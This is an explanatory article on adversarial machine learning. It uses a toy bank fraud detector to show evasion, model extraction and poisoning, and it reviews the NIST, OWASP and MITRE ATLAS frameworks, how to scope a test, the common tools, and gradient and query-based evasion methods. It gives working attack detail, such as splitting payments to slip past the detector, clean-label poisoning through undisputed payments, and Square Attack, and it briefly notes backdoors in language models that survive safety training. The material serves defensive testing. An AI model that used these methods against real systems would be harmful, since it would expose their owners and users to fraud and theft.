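# Evasion, model extraction and poisoning: how attacks on AI models differ by lifecycle stage and how playbooks test for them

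## Three attacks and the stage of a model's life each one strikes

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. These models learn their behaviour from statistical patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer, which gives attackers openings that ordinary software does not have. The field predates today's chatbots. In 2004, researchers showed that altered messages could fool the simple linear models inside spam filters, and in 2006 others used fake network traffic to mislead a system that wrote detection signatures for computer worms.

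Much of the research concerns three attacks. In evasion, the attacker changes an input so that a model already in use gives the output the attacker wants. In model extraction, the attacker sends the model queries and uses the answers to work out its parameters or build another model that behaves like it. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the model itself, most often before release, by tampering with its training data, its parameters or the code that produces it. These attacks need different access, happen at different times and leave different evidence, so a test for one can easily miss the others.

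### From past payments to a working model

Take an imaginary bank that wants to stop fraudulent online payments. It has records of past payments. Each record lists some facts about the payment, which engineers call features, and a label, "fraud" or "legitimate", which comes mostly from following up customers' complaints. From these records the bank wants a formula that can score payments nobody has labelled yet. A toy version would be:

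s = 0.4a + 1.5n + 2.0d − 4

Here a is the amount in hundreds of euros, n is 1 if the payee is new and 0 if not, and d is 1 if the payment comes from an unfamiliar device and 0 if not. The function p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns s into a probability of fraud, and the bank blocks a payment when p is above 0.5, which happens when s is above zero. The four fixed numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters. A payment of €500 to a new payee from an unfamiliar device has s = 2.0 + 1.5 + 2.0 − 4 = 1.5, so p is about 0.82 and the bank blocks it. A large language model has billions of weights and produces text, but its weights are set in much the same way.

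Training sets the weights, starting from arbitrary values. It repeatedly measures the loss, which is how wrong the model is on the labelled examples. A common choice of loss is −ln(p) for a payment that really was fraud and −ln(1 − p) for one that was legitimate, so the loss on the €500 payment above is 0.20 if it was fraud and 1.70 if it was legitimate. The gradient is the list of slopes showing how the loss would change if each weight rose a little. In this model, the slope for a weight is (p − y) times the matching feature, where y is 1 for fraud and 0 for legitimate. If the €500 payment is labelled "legitimate", the slope for the device weight is 0.82, so the training program lowers that weight slightly. It repeats this over all the records until the loss stops falling.

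Next the bank tests the model on payments held out of training and counts how much fraud the model catches and how many honest customers it would block. If the results are good enough, the bank deploys the model. From then on the payment system queries the model by sending it the features of each new payment, and gets back a score or a decision. Fraud changes, so the bank retrains the model every few months on recent payments, which brings data from deployment back into training.

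Language models pass through the same stages, but with more steps and more companies involved. A developer first trains a model on huge amounts of text from the internet (pre-training), then trains it further on smaller sets of good answers and human preferences (fine-tuning). A second company may fine-tune it again, and a third may build it into a product, adding its own instructions and documents.

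### One fraud detector, attacked three ways

A thief with a customer's stolen login wants €500. As a single payment, the transfer fails. As five payments of €100, each one scores 0.4 + 1.5 + 2.0 − 4 = −0.1 and goes through. That is evasion. The weights have not moved, and the model treats everybody else as it did before. A thief who knows the weights can find the trick by taking the gradient with respect to the features, with the weights held still, and reading off which change lowers the score fastest. One who doesn't know them can try variations and see what passes. (A real detector would count recent payments too, and the thief would have to look for some other gap.)

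Now suppose the bank also sells its fraud score to online shops through a programming interface. An attacker signs up as a shop, submits made-up payments and records the scores. If the interface returns exact probabilities, four well-chosen payments give four equations, which the attacker can solve for the model's four unknowns. With a realistic model, the attacker would more likely collect many scores and train a substitute on them. The bank's service keeps working, but the bank has lost exclusive use of a model it paid to build, and the attacker has a private copy on which to practise evasion.

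To poison the model, the attacker needs to know only that the bank labels a payment "legitimate" if nobody disputes it within sixty days. The attacker opens accounts, logs in from one unfamiliar device after another, sends money between the accounts and disputes nothing. Each payment enters the next training set with d = 1 and the label "legitimate", which pushes the device weight down. If enough of these payments lower the weight from 2.0 to 0.3, the original €500 payment scores −0.2 and passes for any thief who sends it. A dishonest employee could get the same result faster by changing the weight to 0.3 in the model's file. A more careful attacker might plant a backdoor during training and trigger it in deployment, which requires access at both stages. The OWASP AI Exchange's *3. Development-time threats* gives the example of a fraudulent transaction that passes because it is for one specific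 amount.

### NIST's taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the most systematic classification of these attacks. It sorts them by the stage at which the attacker acts and by the attacker's goal, knowledge and control over the system. It covers predictive models, such as the fraud detector, separately from generative ones, such as chatbots. The document is voluntary guidance, and NIST plans to update it every year.

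The taxonomy mainly divides attacks by whether they occur during training or deployment. Poisoning occurs during training, while evasion and the privacy attacks occur during deployment. The taxonomy barely covers attacks on testing before release, because researchers have mostly ignored them.

An attacker's goal can be to compromise availability, integrity or privacy. An attack on availability keeps other people from getting timely and reliable service. An attack on integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants, and evasion is the clearest example. Poisoning can serve either goal. It attacks integrity when the thief lowers the device weight, and availability when someone feeds the bank so many bad examples that it has to switch the detector off. The stage doesn't determine the goal either. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker sends inputs that make the model do as much computation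 as possible. This attacks availability at deployment and requires only the right to send queries. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the model's output.

Extraction is classified as a privacy attack, even though it need not involve anyone's personal data. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the field now uses "privacy" where conventional security would say "confidentiality", and that the word covers secrets about the model as well as about the people in its training data. The same category includes membership inference, which determines whether a particular record was in the training data, and data reconstruction, which recovers what such records contained. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can influence what a model reveals, protects against both of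 these attacks on training data but gives no guarantee against extraction.

The attacker's means come down to six capabilities, which look like this at the bank:

| NIST's name | What it means | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Inserting or changing training examples | Making payments that will enter the next training set |
| Model control | Changing the parameters, or sending in harmful updates to them | Editing the file of weights |
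| Testing data control | Changing inputs to the deployed model | Splitting €500 into five payments |
| Label limit | Whether the attacker can set the labels of training examples | The bank assigns the labels, so the attacker must earn the label "legitimate" |
| Source code control | Changing the training code or a library it uses | Tampering with an open-source package that the bank's engineers install |
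| Query access | Sending inputs and seeing the outputs | Subscribing to the scoring service |

Two of these names are misleading. "Testing data control" means control over the inputs the deployed model receives, not over the held-out payments the bank uses to test its model. "Label limit" is a restriction: the attacker cannot set labels, which makes the attack harder. The attacker in the poisoning example faces this restriction. Researchers call that attack clean-label poisoning because the payments between the attacker's own accounts are not fraud, so their labels are correct.

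The list of six capabilities also omits tampering with the held-out examples. An attacker who could do that might hide a poisoned model's fault from the test meant to find it. The OWASP AI Exchange does include test and validation data among the things whose integrity a developer should check.

The list differs slightly for generative models. It includes control of resources that the model reads while it works, such as web pages and documents. This control makes some forms of prompt injection possible, in which an attacker's text overrides the developer's instructions.

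An attacker's knowledge is separate from their capability. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and usually its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can send queries but knows little or nothing else. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. The attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, or have data resembling the training set. An employee who can read the bank's weights file but not write to it can mount white-box evasion but cannot poison the model. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, since they use only the interfaces that every customer uses, and justify white-box analysis as a way to measure a system against the worst case. Extraction moves an attacker from black-box toward white-box knowledge, so they describe it as often a step toward further attacks.

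### Two meanings of "model poisoning"

NIST and the OWASP AI Exchange, the other large public reference on AI security, use conflicting terms. The Exchange is an open guide written by more than 170 security specialists, and parts of it feed into international standards and those for the EU's AI Act. It uses "model poisoning" in its broad sense to mean manipulating anything in development that shapes the model's behaviour. This includes changing training data, changing parameters, code, configuration or libraries in the development environment, and using a supplied model that somebody has already tampered with. An entry in the Exchange's *4. Runtime conventional security threats* extends the term to an intruder altering the weights inside the live system, so poisoning can also happen after release.

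NIST uses "poisoning" as the general term and "model poisoning" only for attacks that work through control of the model. By that definition, the fake payments at the bank are data poisoning, and only the employee with the weights file commits model poisoning. Most research on model poisoning concerns federated learning, where many devices or organisations train one shared model by sending updates to a central server, so a single dishonest participant can send a harmful update. NIST's glossary is slightly inconsistent. Its entry for poisoning attacks describes model poisoning as modifying the training process itself, which would seem to include tampering with training code, but its entry for model poisoning mentions only control of the model.

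The narrow sense of "model poisoning" is more useful to testers because data poisoning and model poisoning require different tests. Testers look for data poisoning by examining training examples, and for model poisoning by comparing the weights with a trusted copy or inspecting the updates that formed them. A contract that requires a supplier to "test for model poisoning" could refer to either kind of test or both, so it should specify which.

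Extraction also goes by several names. The OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats* calls it model exfiltration and lists model stealing and model distillation as alternatives, although distillation, training one model on another's outputs, is also a routine and legitimate technique. All these names refer to copying a model through its inputs and outputs. The OWASP AI Exchange uses a separate term, direct model leak, for breaking into a server and taking the weights file, which can yield an exact copy. NIST classifies attacks that infer a model's details from its power consumption or electromagnetic emissions as extraction, while OWASP classifies them as direct leaks.

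### What each attack leaves behind

The table separates data poisoning from model poisoning because the evidence differs.

| Attack | What the attacker must touch | When the attacker acts | When harm appears | What trace remains | Who can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Inputs to the deployed model | During deployment | At once, on the altered input | The altered input in the logs; sometimes a run of very similar queries before it | The organisation running the product, from logs and from later complaints |
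| Model extraction | The query interface, or someone's record of queries and answers | During deployment, usually over many queries | Later, when the attacker uses the copy, often out of the owner's sight | Heavy use, with inputs that are oddly random, uniform or wide-ranging | Whoever operates the interface and can tie queries to accounts |
| Data poisoning | Training examples, at their source, in transit or in storage | During data collection or training | After the next training run, once the model is in use | The bad examples, if the developer has kept the training set | The developer or the data supplier; a buyer of the finished model sees only its behaviour |
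| Model poisoning | The weights, or the updates that form them | During training or supply, or on the live system | As soon as the altered model runs | A mismatch with the approved checksum, if somebody recorded one | Whoever holds a trusted copy to compare |

The entries for traces describe the best case for a defender. An attacker searching for an evasion tends to send a series of slightly different inputs with gradually rising confidence values, according to the OWASP AI Exchange, and software can look for such clusters. But the final input is built to resemble normal ones, so checks for unusual inputs often miss it. Recent black-box methods also typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues, and a patient attacker could spread those over many accounts. Extraction is hard to tell apart from legitimate use because a large customer may also send great numbers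 of varied queries, so a person needs to look into any alarm. An attacker who harvests another customer's logs leaves no query pattern.

The bank's usual accuracy figures will show poisoning that makes the detector worse on ordinary payments. They will probably miss poisoning that causes errors only on rare inputs, because the held-out payments are unlikely to contain any, and a reviewer can't find it by reading the model's weights.

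The last column also depends on who hosts and trains the model. The OWASP AI Exchange's *0. AI Security Overview* distinguishes organisations that use a model hosted by a supplier, those that run a model obtained elsewhere and those that train or adapt one. A bank using a hosted model can log its own queries and track its own fraud losses, but it cannot see the training data or the weights, so it has to ask the supplier for evidence. A bank that downloads a model can check that the file matches the one the supplier published. This check is worth doing, but it cannot detect poisoning that happened before publication.

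### Why the stage matters for repair

Once the device weight has dropped to 0.3, every copy of the detector uses that weight, which also affects the scores that the shops buy. The weight stays at 0.3 even if the attacker leaves or the bank closes the attacker's accounts, so the bank has to find the bad records, remove them and retrain the detector. Poison forensics can help find those records by tracing a wrong output back to the training examples responsible.

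Developers can sometimes repair a poisoned model without fully retraining it, by pruning it (removing parts it can do without) or fine-tuning it on clean data. The OWASP AI Exchange describes selective amnesia, which makes a model forget both its task and any backdoor, then reteaches it the task with as little as 0.1% of the original training data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it ran about 30 times faster than training from scratch. This result is encouraging for small classifiers but is little evidence about large language models, where repair looks harder. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies in which backdoors in pre-trained models survived later fine-tuning by other users and, in one case, additional safety training. Since many products may use the same pre-trained model, one successful poisoning can affect unrelated companies.

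Evasion and extraction are harder to sustain, because both normally need access that the owner can take away. The bank can suspend an account, return rounded scores instead of exact ones, or cap the number of queries. It can also change the model, which may break an attack that worked before. Query caps suit some systems badly, however. The OWASP AI Exchange names real-time fraud detection as a possible exception, since a limit could delay the payments that the detector is meant to check.

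This protection also stops working once an attacker has copied the model, because the attacker no longer needs the account. They can search for evasions on the copy for as long as it takes, then send the bank one finished payment. An attacker who can get a similar model elsewhere can even skip the copying, because inputs that fool one model often fool another.

Regular retraining makes the stages overlap. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter. In another case, somebody submitted many near-identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which led the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family. Both attacks were poisoning, even though the systems were already deployed and the attackers used them much as any member of the public could, because the models kept learning from what they received. The imaginary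 bank is exposed in the same way, since anyone who can make a payment can add a line to its training data sixty days later.

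## What a testing playbook contains and how a test is scoped

A playbook is a written procedure for attacking one's own system, detailed enough for another team to repeat. It records what the testers may attack, which attackers they imitate, what steps they take, what counts as a failure and when they must run the test again. Without one, a "red-team exercise" on the bank's fraud detector could mean a month of expert work or an afternoon with a free tool. If the results changed the following year, nobody could tell whether the detector had changed or only the testing had.

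Each of the main public references covers only part of a playbook for evasion, extraction and poisoning. The OWASP AI Exchange sets out a process, the OWASP AI Testing Guide lists tests, and MITRE ATLAS catalogues what attackers do. OWASP is a nonprofit foundation for software security, and MITRE is an American nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government.

### The eight steps

*AI security testing*, a chapter of OWASP's AI Exchange, sets out a general approach in eight steps. It describes each step in about a line and leaves the documentation to the team. The last column shows what records the bank might have after each step.

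| Step | The work | What the bank has at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define objectives and scope | Agree on the purpose and limits of the test, in line with the bank's legal duties and its approach to risk | A signed scope, covering the detector and the scoring service sold to shops |
| 2. Understand the AI system | Collect details of the model, its uses and where it runs | A system description, including the sixty-day labelling rule and a list of who can edit the weights |
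| 3. Identify potential threats | Work out who might attack, and through which openings | A threat model for each attacker |
| 4. Develop attack scenarios | Turn the threats into specific attempts, including unusual cases | A test plan, with entries such as "move €500 from a stolen account to a new payee" |
| 5. Execute the tests | Run the attempts by hand or with software | A log of inputs, outputs and model versions |
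| 6. Assess the risk | Document each weakness and judge how much it matters | A findings report |
| 7. Prioritise and mitigate | Choose fixes, make them and estimate the risk that remains | An action plan, and a decision on which risks to accept |
| 8. Validate the fixes | Attack the repaired system again | A retest result that closes each finding or reopens it |

Step 2 comes before step 3 because a tester who looked only at the formula and its weights would leave ordinary customers off the list of attackers. Customers can poison the detector only because of the bank's labelling rule.

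The threat model should also state how long each attacker could keep up an attack. OWASP's evasion test has testers keep searching for as long as the attacker would be able and willing to. A thief with one stolen login may have an hour before the customer notices, while a gang that subscribes to the scoring service by posing as a shop may have months.

For prompt injection tests, OWASP tells testers to use the same versions and settings as in production, and to send their attacks through the system's own interface so that the usual filters apply. The same approach makes sense for the bank, whose detector probably works alongside fixed rules such as a daily transfer limit. A thief gains nothing from an evasion that gets past the formula but breaks one of those rules. OWASP also advises testers of AI agents (models that can take actions by using other software) to check first that each control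 works under normal conditions, because a control that fails under attack may never have worked.

A retest has to include the attack that succeeded, variations of it, and honest payments, which OWASP calls positive testing. Suppose the testers move €500 as five payments of €100, and the bank responds by adding up each day's payments to a new payee before scoring them. When the testers repeat the attack, the second payment brings the total to €200, the score is 0.8 + 1.5 + 2.0 − 4 = 0.3, and the bank blocks it. But five payments of €100 to five different new payees still score −0.1 each and go through. The fix also blocks the second payment when a customer with a new phone pays a new builder €100 in the morning and €100 in the afternoon, and the bank has to decide whether the fix is worth that.

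### Three strategies, but few written procedures

OWASP divides security testing into three strategies. In conventional security testing, also called penetration testing, specialists try to break into the computers, networks and accounts around the model. At the bank, they would try to reach the weights file or the training records. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* puts direct tampering with a live model in this category.

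Performance validation measures a model's accuracy on held-out examples against agreed acceptance criteria. Companies already do this to find ordinary faults and to notice when a model is out of date. OWASP also relies on it to detect data poisoning and model poisoning, because both permanently change the model's behaviour.

This works for some poisoning. Say the bank's test set contains 200 frauds, of which 60 look like the €500 transfer to a new payee from an unfamiliar device. The detector catches all 60 with its original weights but misses them all with the device weight cut to 0.3, so the share of fraud it catches falls by at least 30 percentage points. But a backdoor tied to one exact amount would probably leave that share unchanged, so the bank needs other tests for backdoors.

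The third strategy is simulated attack, in which testers do to the model what an attacker would do. OWASP names evasion, extraction and poisoning as the key threats to test for in predictive AI. As of late August 2026, however, its chapter had step-by-step procedures only for evasion and prompt injection.

Poisoning at least has a place under performance validation, but extraction has no equivalent. The evasion procedure comes closest, because testers check whether an attacker could build a surrogate model (a stand-in for the target) and use it to prepare evasions. But a surrogate can be good enough for that and still be a poor copy of the detector. Testers may also train it on data from elsewhere, without sending the bank any queries. The bank therefore learns little from passing this test about whether a shop could copy the scoring service and cancel its subscription.

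OWASP does describe one poisoning check, for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. Testers add or edit documents through whatever access a real attacker would have, such as a wiki or a shared drive, and measure whether the answers change. The check covers poisoning of the documents the model retrieves, but not of its training data.

So a team could follow the chapter closely, test the detector for evasion, calculate the usual accuracy figures and wrongly believe it had covered all three attacks. It also needs to find or write procedures for extraction and poisoning, or report that it left them untested. In its advice on testing AI agents, OWASP likewise states that "coverage gaps are findings."

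### The AI Testing Guide's list

The AI Testing Guide is a separate OWASP project that splits the subject into 32 numbered tests. SecureLayer7's *AI Pentesting* dates version 1.0 to November 2025, and OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, its label for early-stage work. There are 14 tests of the application, seven of the model, six of the infrastructure and five of the data. Seven of the 32 matter most here:

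- **Application:** model extraction (APP-09).
- **Model:** evasion (MOD-01), runtime model poisoning (MOD-02) and poisoned training sets (MOD-03).
- **Infrastructure:** supply-chain tampering (INF-01), fine-tuning poisoning (INF-05) and development-time model theft (INF-06).

This list gives extraction and poisoning their own tests, which fills at least part of the gap in the AI Exchange's chapter. It also distinguishes four places a tester has to look for poison: the stored training examples, the smaller fine-tuning dataset, files from suppliers, and the live model.

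The grouping can mislead a buyer, though. A bank that orders "model testing" would get tests for evasion and poisoned training sets, but not extraction. "Data testing" would cover matters such as leaked training data, harmful content and consent, but not poisoned training sets. A contract should therefore list tests by number. None of the 32 titles mentions tampering with the held-out data that a developer uses to check a model, so the bank would have to add that test itself. NIST's list of attacker capabilities also omits such tampering.

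### MITRE ATLAS and its emulation playbooks

MITRE modelled ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) on ATT&CK, its catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. Both consist of tactics, the attacker's aims at different points in an attack, and techniques, the ways of achieving them. The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen come from ATT&CK, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, and two are specific to AI.

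One of these two is AI Model Access, which ranges from using a product built on the model to knowing all the model's internals. The other, AI Attack Staging, covers preparation, such as training a surrogate (MITRE calls it a proxy model) or crafting inputs to fool the target. Attackers can do some of this work offline, where it is hard to stop.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025, and CyberDefenders counted about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so a test plan should state which release it uses.

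MITRE also rates how much evidence there is for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if real attackers have used it. MITRE rates evading a model and poisoning training data as realized. It rates copying a private model through queries, to stage further attacks on that model, as demonstrated.

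These ratings help a bank decide what to test first, but the broad headings can mislead. MITRE rates "Manipulate AI Model" as realized, but the techniques under that heading have different ratings. Hiding malware in a model file is realized, while poisoning the model's weights is only demonstrated. MITRE's entry for poisoned weights also includes training on bad data, so it is broader than NIST's "model poisoning". The ratings apply to techniques in general and don't measure how likely anyone is to try one on a particular bank.

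ATLAS describes attacks but doesn't include procedures for testing them. MITRE's Secure AI project, a collaboration with companies including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike, has started to write these procedures. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes playbooks for emulating attacks, in which testers reproduce an attacker's known methods step by step. The early scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The supporting code lets testers choose which model to attack. It uses Ansible, a tool for automating computer setup whose scripts are also called playbooks. In May 2026 MITRE planned to publish the code and connect it to Caldera, its software for automating simulated attacks.

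Cunningham and Dotter mention no playbook for classifier evasion, model extraction or poisoning. OWASP and MITRE addressed prompt injection early, probably because so many companies now run chatbots and a tester needs little more than a text box to try it. A team testing a fraud detector has less ready-made guidance.

### Scoping the fraud detector under three attackers

To scope its test, the bank takes each attacker in turn, goes down the list of tests and asks whether that person could carry out the attack. Suppose it is worried about these three:

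- **An outside customer** has a bank account and, posing as a shop, a subscription to the scoring service. The customer sees scores but not weights.
- **A data supplier** sells the bank 50,000 labelled payments a year, because the bank sees too little fraud of its own. The supplier chooses the records and the labels but has no access to the bank's systems.
- **An insider** is an engineer who can read and change the training records, the training code and the weights, including those on the live system.

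| Test | Outside customer | Data supplier | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion (MOD-01) | Test, using queries only | Leave out: the supplier sends no payments | Test, with the weights known |
| Model extraction (APP-09) | Test | Leave out: the supplier sees no scores | Leave out: the engineer can copy the file |
| Poisoned training sets (MOD-03) | Test, using payments a customer could make | Test, with false labels allowed | Test, including edits to stored records |
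| Runtime model poisoning (MOD-02) | Leave out: the weights change only at retraining | Leave out: no access to the live system | Test |
| Supply-chain tampering (INF-01) | Leave out: customers supply no software or datasets | Test the delivery of the data | Test the training code and its libraries |
| Fine-tuning poisoning (INF-05) | Leave out: the bank trains from scratch | Leave out: same reason | Leave out: same reason |
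| Development-time theft (INF-06) | Leave out: no access to development systems | Leave out: the supplier never receives the model | Test |

Evasion and extraction are the obvious tests for the customer, since OWASP's *Input threats* lists both among attacks on a deployed system. MITRE's *Extract AI Model* notes that an attacker may copy a model just to avoid paying for each query, so the extraction test should allow for that motive as well as a criminal one. The customer also gets a poisoning test, because undisputed payments become training data after sixty days. For now, an attacker has to tie up real money to poison the data this way. If the bank started training on the payments that shops submit for scoring, a fake shop could send invented ones for little more than the price of a query, and the test would need a much larger poisoning budget.

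The supplier is more dangerous in one respect, because it can directly label a fraud "legitimate", which a customer can't do. The supplier may also be a victim, since ATLAS includes attacks in which somebody alters the labels that an outside labelling service produces. Checking the delivery shows whether the bank received the file the supplier sent, but not whether the labels in it are correct, so the bank must also examine the records. OWASP's *Development-time threats* suggests monitoring the training data for statistical anomalies.

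Much of the insider test is conventional security work that checks who can change which file, who approves the change, and whether anyone would notice. OWASP recommends recording a checksum of the approved weights after training and comparing it before deployment and at every update. The bank has to keep the checksum where the engineer can't alter it. Even then, a matching checksum can't rule out poisoned records in the last training run.

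The bank's reason for leaving out the engineer's extraction test applies only to staff who can access the weights file. A call-centre worker who sees scores all day has access more like an outside customer's, so the bank needs a separate entry for call-centre staff if it is worried about them.

Some of these omissions depend on the results of other tests. The bank tests the customer's evasion with queries only, because the customer doesn't know the weights. OWASP accepts that reasoning where an attacker is very unlikely to steal the model. But if the penetration testers get hold of the weights file from outside, or the extraction test produces a near-perfect copy, that reasoning no longer holds, and the bank should repeat the customer's test with the weights known. Beside each omission, the scope should state the fact that justifies it and who will report a change in that fact. For instance,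 fine-tuning poisoning comes back into scope as soon as the bank buys a pre-trained model and adapts it.

Attackers can also combine methods. CyberDefenders describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it handled wrongly, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. Testing extraction and evasion separately could have produced a modest finding for each and missed how well the two worked together.

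A supplier could also plant a backdoor for an accomplice with an ordinary customer account to trigger later. If the testers treat the two separately, they may find nothing odd in a few dozen poisoned records out of 50,000, and a search for evasions is unlikely to find the exact trigger amount. The bank should add the pair to its threat model as a fourth attacker.

### What the common tools cover

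Once the scope is settled, testers can look for software. OWASP reviews several open-source tools and marks which threats each one covers. The table gives its assessment of five of these tools.

| Tool | Developer | Attacks covered | Input data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | IBM and the Linux Foundation's AI and data arm | Evasion, extraction, development-time model poisoning, and inference of training data | Text, images, audio, video and tables |
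| Foolbox | Mostly academic researchers | Evasion | Text and images |
| TextAttack | Mostly academic researchers | Evasion and development-time model poisoning | Text |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Evasion and direct prompt injection | Text |
| garak | NVIDIA | Evasion and direct prompt injection | Text |

ART is the only one of the five tools that suits the fraud detector well. It is the only one that OWASP marks as handling tabular data, and the only one marked for extraction. It also works with scikit-learn and XGBoost, two libraries that engineers often use to build fraud detectors. TextAttack suits models that classify text, such as spam filters, while PyRIT and garak are for chatbots and other products built on language models.

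OWASP marks ART and TextAttack for "development time model poisoning" and none of the five tools for "training data poisoning". But the AI Exchange's broad definition of model poisoning includes changes to training data, so it's unclear from these marks whether either tool can insert bad examples, alter weights or do both. The review also dates from September 2024 and has some inconsistencies, such as listing PyRIT as a text-only tool that supports speech recognition. Testers should check the current documentation before relying on any of these entries.

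Attackers can download the same software. MITRE names ART and Foolbox among the research libraries that an adversary could adapt for attacks, so a bank that tests with them at least learns how well its models resist freely available attacks. OWASP warns that such tools often contain only curated versions of published attacks and may miss new ones.

The testers also need to know what a real input looks like. A general-purpose attack run on the bank's formula without restrictions might lower the score by setting d to 0.4, which would mean a device that is 40% unfamiliar. No thief can send that payment, so before the search begins, the testers have to write down which values each feature can take and which features an attacker could change.

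## Testing a classifier for evasion

Once the bank's testers have written down which payments an attacker could really send, testing for evasion becomes a search. They start from an input x that the model classifies correctly, with true label y, and look for a change δ that makes the model wrong. In its standard form, the problem is to

maximise L(x + δ, y) over every δ of size at most ε

where L is the loss and the weights stay fixed. If the change tips the model into a wrong answer, x + δ is an adversarial example. The number ε is the perturbation limit.

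Researchers measure the size of δ in several ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one feature, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, and L0 is the number of features that changed. A common limit for photographs is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, which lets every pixel value change by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A robustness figure means little without its limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn every picture the same grey, which no classifier could label.

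### How small changes add up

The toy fraud detector has three features, but a real one might have 1,000. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a fraudulent payment scores 0.4, so the bank blocks it. The attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.05, a twentieth of its range. Lowering a feature with a positive weight by 0.05, or raising one with a negative weight by the same amount, takes 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 off the score. Over 1,000 features that comes to 0.5, so the score falls from 0.4 to −0.1 and the payment goes through.

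Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.016, so a model can handle random noise well and still fail against an attacker. The same careful shifts have less effect when there are fewer features. With 10 features, they would move the score by just 0.005.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this arithmetic to explain why adversarial examples exist. If the weights have average size m and there are n features, changing each feature by at most ε can move the score by εmn, which grows with n even though ε stays the same. They tested this on a logistic regression, the same kind of model as the toy detector, that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered with ε at 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1.

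### Following the gradient

In a neural network the attacker can't read the right direction off the weights, so the gradient with respect to the input takes their place. Close to x, the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the change:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to feature i. The attacker can choose each δᵢ separately, anywhere from −ε to ε, so each product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

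δ = ε · sign(g)

In a model like the bank's, gᵢ is (p − y) times the feature's weight. For a fraud, y is 1 and p − y is negative, so the formula moves every feature against the sign of its weight, as the attacker did above. The method is exact for this model because the score is a weighted sum. For a neural network it is an approximation, but often good enough. With a single gradient calculation per image, Goodfellow and colleagues raised one network's error rate on handwritten digits to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

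The straight-line picture explains simple models better than deep ones. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements along the line from an ordinary image to its adversarial version. The networks behaved less linearly in that direction than in a random one, which contradicts the assumption behind the 2014 explanation. It also suggests that one large step may miss the best change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead:

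1. Start at a random point within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient there, and move each feature by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Bring any feature that has passed the limit back to it. If a pixel began at 100 and ε is 8, a step from 107 to 109 becomes a step to 108.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops rising, then start again from another random point.

Steps 2 and 3 together are xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ)), where "clip" stands for the correction in step 3.

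Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images to see whether the starting point mattered. The final losses were all close together, so the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, which became the usual white-box test. The conjecture doesn't help when a model's gradients are misleading, which later became a considerable problem for the field.

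### Attacks without the weights

An attacker posing as a shop sees the classifier's scores but not its gradients. The attacker could estimate a gradient by changing one input value slightly at a time, but a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so each estimate would take about that many queries.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour channel in each stripe by the full ε. It then picks a random square, raises or lowers each colour channel in it to the ε limit, and queries the model. If the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class shrinks, the attack keeps the change; otherwise it discards it. The squares get smaller as the search continues.

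This crude procedure works very well on undefended networks. With ε at 0.05, it fooled ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on every test image the network had originally classified correctly. It needed an average of 73 queries, with a median of 11. On another network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the opening stripes were usually enough.

These numbers affect how much protection a query limit provides. OWASP estimates that evasion without knowledge of the model takes thousands of queries, and calculates that 10,000 queries at one a minute would take about seven days. At the same rate, 73 queries take 73 minutes. However, Square Attack needs scores. An attacker who learns only "blocked" or "allowed" has to use slower methods, such as the Boundary Attack, which moves along the border between the two answers. The thief with a stolen login faces even more difficulty, because every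 query is a real payment attempt that the customer might notice.

In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts inputs without querying the target. The attacker runs PGD on a surrogate, which might be a public model, one trained on similar data or one built from the target's answers, and then sends the finished inputs to the target. This can work because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes.

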